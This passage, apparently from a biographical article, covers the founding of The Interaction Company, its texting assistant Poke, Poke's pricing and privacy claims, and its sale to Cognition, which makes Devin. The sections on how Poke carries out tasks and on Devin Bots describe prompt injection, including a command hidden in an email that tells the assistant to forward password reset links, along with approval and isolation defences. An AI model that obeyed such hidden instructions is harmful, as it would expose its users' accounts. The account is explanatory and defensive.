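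Besides secrecy, developers had another reason to resist thorough audits, which might reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose the company to legal liability. According to the paper, Google claimed while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated. They feared that black-box audits would become the permanent standard and give the public false confidence. They demanded that auditors at least disclose what access they had, so that readers could judge the results. They also sent a comment on the subject to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was drawing up guidelines for evaluating AI.

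"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" described auditors' access almost three years ago. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by evaluating the models itself. This power does not give independent auditors a general right to white-box access.

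## The Interaction Company, Poke and the sale to Cognition

In 2024, his last year at CDTM, von Hagen founded The Interaction Company of California with Felix Schlegel. Earlybird, one of the company's investors, gives the same founding year on its portfolio page, *The Interaction Company of California*, and places the business in Palo Alto. The company was advertising for a design engineer by 21 September 2024, according to the job board startups.gallery.

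The lead investor was General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. Its *Seeding the Future with The Interaction Company of California* (2025) describes the founders as long-time collaborators who had done research at Stanford, MIT and Cambridge and worked at Tesla and Apple. Von Hagen was at MIT and Tesla, so the other affiliations are presumably Schlegel's. The post also credits both men with starting TUM Boring. Schlegel was not one of the team's five leaders in 2021, though he may have been another member.

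General Catalyst announced on 8 September 2025 that it was leading the company's seed round. According to the news site COINTURK FINANCE, the company raised $15 million at a valuation of $100 million. On those figures, the new investors would have received 13 to 15 percent of the company, depending on whether the valuation included their money. The individual backers included Ken Howery, a co-founder of PayPal, and Arash Ferdowsi, a co-founder of Dropbox. The founders of Cognition, which later bought the business, also invested.

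Both investment firms list von Hagen only as a founder. His profile on Product Hunt, a site where people present and vote on new software, is no more specific about his role and reads "building Poke.com @ Interaction".

### From an email program to a contact

The founders first planned an email program with built-in automations. They told General Catalyst that they changed their minds after talking with users, who did not want to learn another interface. They then modeled the product on a human executive assistant. Someone who can afford an assistant never sees most of their emails and makes any necessary decisions in a quick exchange of texts.

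Poke works inside messaging services that people already use. A user writes to it in Apple's Messages, WhatsApp or Telegram, as they would to a friend.

The interview with General Catalyst gives the fullest account of how von Hagen thinks an assistant should behave, although it presents the founders' answers jointly. They called existing AI products "robotic, cold" and said they wanted to "bring more humanity into AI". They gave Poke read receipts and typing indicators, and let users interrupt it as they would a person. They hoped people would eventually stop thinking about "using AI" and just text. For the launch, they released a short love story set in Paris as a film, because they would "rather tell a story than make claims".

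The interview appeared on an investor's website, a friendly setting, and the published questions covered the company's impact, its culture and how the founders' thinking had changed. They did not cover the long-term danger that von Hagen had described to TIME in 2023, although his product gave a language model the kind of access that Bing Chat had lacked. The product also had a deliberately strong personality, and its slogan on Product Hunt was "your friend, assistant, or nemesis".

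### How Poke carries out a task

The conversational part of Poke passes work to background agents, according to yopedia's *poke ai assistant*, an entry in an anonymous wiki and so fairly weak evidence. If a user texts Poke to move a meeting, for example, an agent could look up the meeting in the user's calendar, search for a free hour and draft an email to the other participants. The conversational part then texts the result to the user. One likely advantage is that long emails and search results stay with the background agents, while the user deals only with the conversational part, which keeps its messages short.

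Poke also sends messages without being prompted by the user. A language model produces text only when software runs it, so these messages need a trigger, such as a new email or a set time of day. Poke's website describes reminders, tasks it starts ahead of time, and help based on connected services and its memory of the user. Users can set up integrations and automations through "recipes" and share them with others, and developers can write more advanced ones. In a testimonial on the site, Geoffrey Litt writes that he never looks at his inbox anymore. He says Poke texts him about anything important, and a second product, Cora, sends him digests.

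According to the wiki, Poke also waits for the user's approval before high-stakes actions. This protects people from mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, and from prompt injection, the technique von Hagen had used on Bing Chat. For example, an attacker could hide a command in an email telling Poke to forward the user's password reset links.

If Poke needs approval before it forwards anything, the user can refuse. This safeguard depends on the software recognising which actions are high-stakes, and users who get many requests may start approving them without reading. An assistant that requested approval for every action would be safer but would save the user little work.

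### Two launch dates

Some accounts date Poke's launch to September 2025 and others to March 2026. The first date is probably when limited access began, and the second is probably the general release. General Catalyst's post from September 2025 mentions several thousand beta users, and the wiki describes an early-access phase that began that month. During this phase, newcomers had to get past a gatekeeper called the "Bouncer".

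The beta users had exchanged more than half a million messages with Poke, or roughly 100 each if there were 5,000 users. General Catalyst called their retention impressive, and the founders said that some used Poke in place of ChatGPT, even for tasks it was not designed for. These claims come from people with a stake in the company and describe users who had sought out an unfinished product.

Later traffic is better evidence of demand. By July 2026, Poke had handled more than 100 million messages in three months, according to *Cognition收购Poke AI个性成Devin竞争新优势* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. At that rate of over a million messages a day, the whole beta would amount to about half a day's traffic. The figure presumably comes from one of the two companies. It may include automatic messages that nobody had asked for that day, so it does not directly show how many people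 used Poke.

In June 2026, Apple approved Poke for its business messaging platform, through which companies can talk to customers in the Messages app. The approval mattered more for Poke than it would have for an ordinary app, because Poke depended on other companies' messaging services and could lose its users if those companies shut it out.

### Price and privacy

Poke had no fixed price early on. The founders told General Catalyst that the price "adjusts based on who you are" and compared this to student discounts taken "to an extreme". Customers could also bargain with the chatbot. One user, whose otherwise enthusiastic post appears on Poke's website, wrote that "you can haggle with it and go pretty far".

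The comparison with student discounts is generous to the company. Everyone who meets the published rule for a student discount pays the same price. When prices are negotiated, two people can pay different amounts for the same service without knowing why, and the more persistent one gets the better deal. The seller also has an advantage if the customer has already connected an email account, because its software may then have access to receipts, salary letters and travel bookings. Nothing here shows that Poke used such information to set prices, but customers had no easy way to check.

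By October 2026, the website listed a free plan and two paid plans at fixed prices, Pro for $19 a month and Ultra for $199. It included the line "every plan gets all of Poke", but listed real-time background automations only under the paid plans. The free version therefore seems to offer less of the unprompted help that most distinguishes Poke from an ordinary chatbot.

Privacy was the more serious worry, because the assistant is of little use without access to private correspondence. COINTURK FINANCE reported that the company was trying to address users' concerns about this access. Schlegel said that users are in "Maximum Privacy" mode by default, "which creates a complete data firewall". The company also cited SOC 2, a standard under which outside auditors examine how a service company protects customer data. According to the wiki, Poke met the stricter form, which tests the safeguards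 over a period of time.

A firewall of this kind can keep employees from reading a user's messages, but the software still has to read them to do its job. Poke's paid plans advertise "frontier models", the most capable ones available. A start-up with $15 million is unlikely to have trained such models itself, so some of the text probably goes to another company for processing. A SOC 2 audit covers a company's controls and procedures but doesn't test how the model will react to a stranger's email. The paper on audits that von Hagen co-authored was about testing the AI system itself.

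### The sale to Cognition

On 23 July 2026, in a post titled "Welcoming The Interaction Company", Cognition announced that it was acquiring von Hagen's company. Cognition makes Devin, an AI agent that writes software, which it introduced in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Two months before the acquisition, in *More Devins in More Places* (2026), Cognition announced that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $26 billion. Its revenue was running at $492 million a year. Von Hagen already knew Devin, since his Product Hunt profile lists it among the products he had supported.

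Cognition wanted Poke's manner as well as its technology. According to 中财网, one of Cognition's co-founders hoped that Devin would come across more like a colleague with a personality and less like software. The companies also considered using Poke to coordinate Devin's work across tasks and give Devin a longer memory. An agent that works alone for days has to judge when to interrupt someone with a question and then remember the answer, and Poke had been making similar judgements about people's email.

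Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, later made a general argument that helps explain the purchase. In an interview with Fortune, reported by Shao (2026) in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, he rejected the view that AI models will become so capable that "nothing else will matter at all". He argued that as an AI system takes on more, people need more ways to direct it and check its work. If he is right, a company that specialises in how people and machines interact is worth buying even if it has no leading model of its own. But OpenAI and Anthropic are also building agents that act unprompted across connected apps, and they have their own models.

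The Interaction Company had its own reasons to sell. 中财网 reported that Poke was not profitable because it was expensive to run. Each reply uses computing time, and so does monitoring an inbox while its owner is asleep. Under the plan, Poke would become faster and more reliable by using Cognition's infrastructure and models, including SWE-1.7, a programming model. According to Shao, Cognition designs its own models to do software work more cheaply than the leading ones. Those models could reduce Poke's costs if they are also good at booking travel and answering email, which is less certain.

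Cognition did not disclose the price, and the estimate in 中财网's report has no named source. The two companies were closely connected before the sale. Besides the investment by Cognition's founders, General Catalyst had led The Interaction Company's seed round and co-led Cognition's round in May. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Howery co-founded, was also among Cognition's investors. These connections make the sale weaker evidence of Poke's value than a sale to an unconnected buyer would have been, although such overlaps are common in Silicon Valley and do not suggest that the price was wrong.

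### After the sale

Von Hagen and Schlegel moved to Cognition as part of the deal. The acquisition appears to be complete, since Shao wrote in November that Cognition "acquired" the company in July and was already using its technology in a new product. Poke remained a separate service, and its website still offered all three plans in October.

The new product, Devin Bots, came out on 17 November 2026. A Devin Bot manages a team of Devin agents on a project that may last for weeks. If asked to build an Android version of an iPhone app, for example, it divides the work among agents and updates the result whenever the iPhone version changes. It joins a team's workplace chat, remembers earlier discussions, and contacts people when it is stuck or needs a decision. Colleagues can also text it over iMessage. Shao does not specify which parts came from The Interaction Company, but the texting, memory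 and unprompted messages resemble Poke's.

The security problem also applies to Cognition's Devin Bots, which read outside material that may contain hidden instructions and can change a company's code. Wu told Fortune that Cognition runs the bots on separate cloud computers, away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops. Administrators decide which code and tools each bot can reach, and network controls are supposed to stop unauthorised data transfers even if a model obeys a malicious instruction. These measures are meant to limit the damage when a model is fooled, whereas Poke's approval step relies on the user to notice that something is wrong.

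Cognition reported that use of the bots among its few dozen early customers grew tenfold in two weeks. The company as a whole has also grown quickly since it bought von Hagen's start-up. On 3 December 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* that Cognition had raised its third funding round of the year at three times its May valuation, and that its revenue was running at more than $1.4 billion a year. Von Hagen's responsibilities at Cognition and his part in Devin Bots are unclear.
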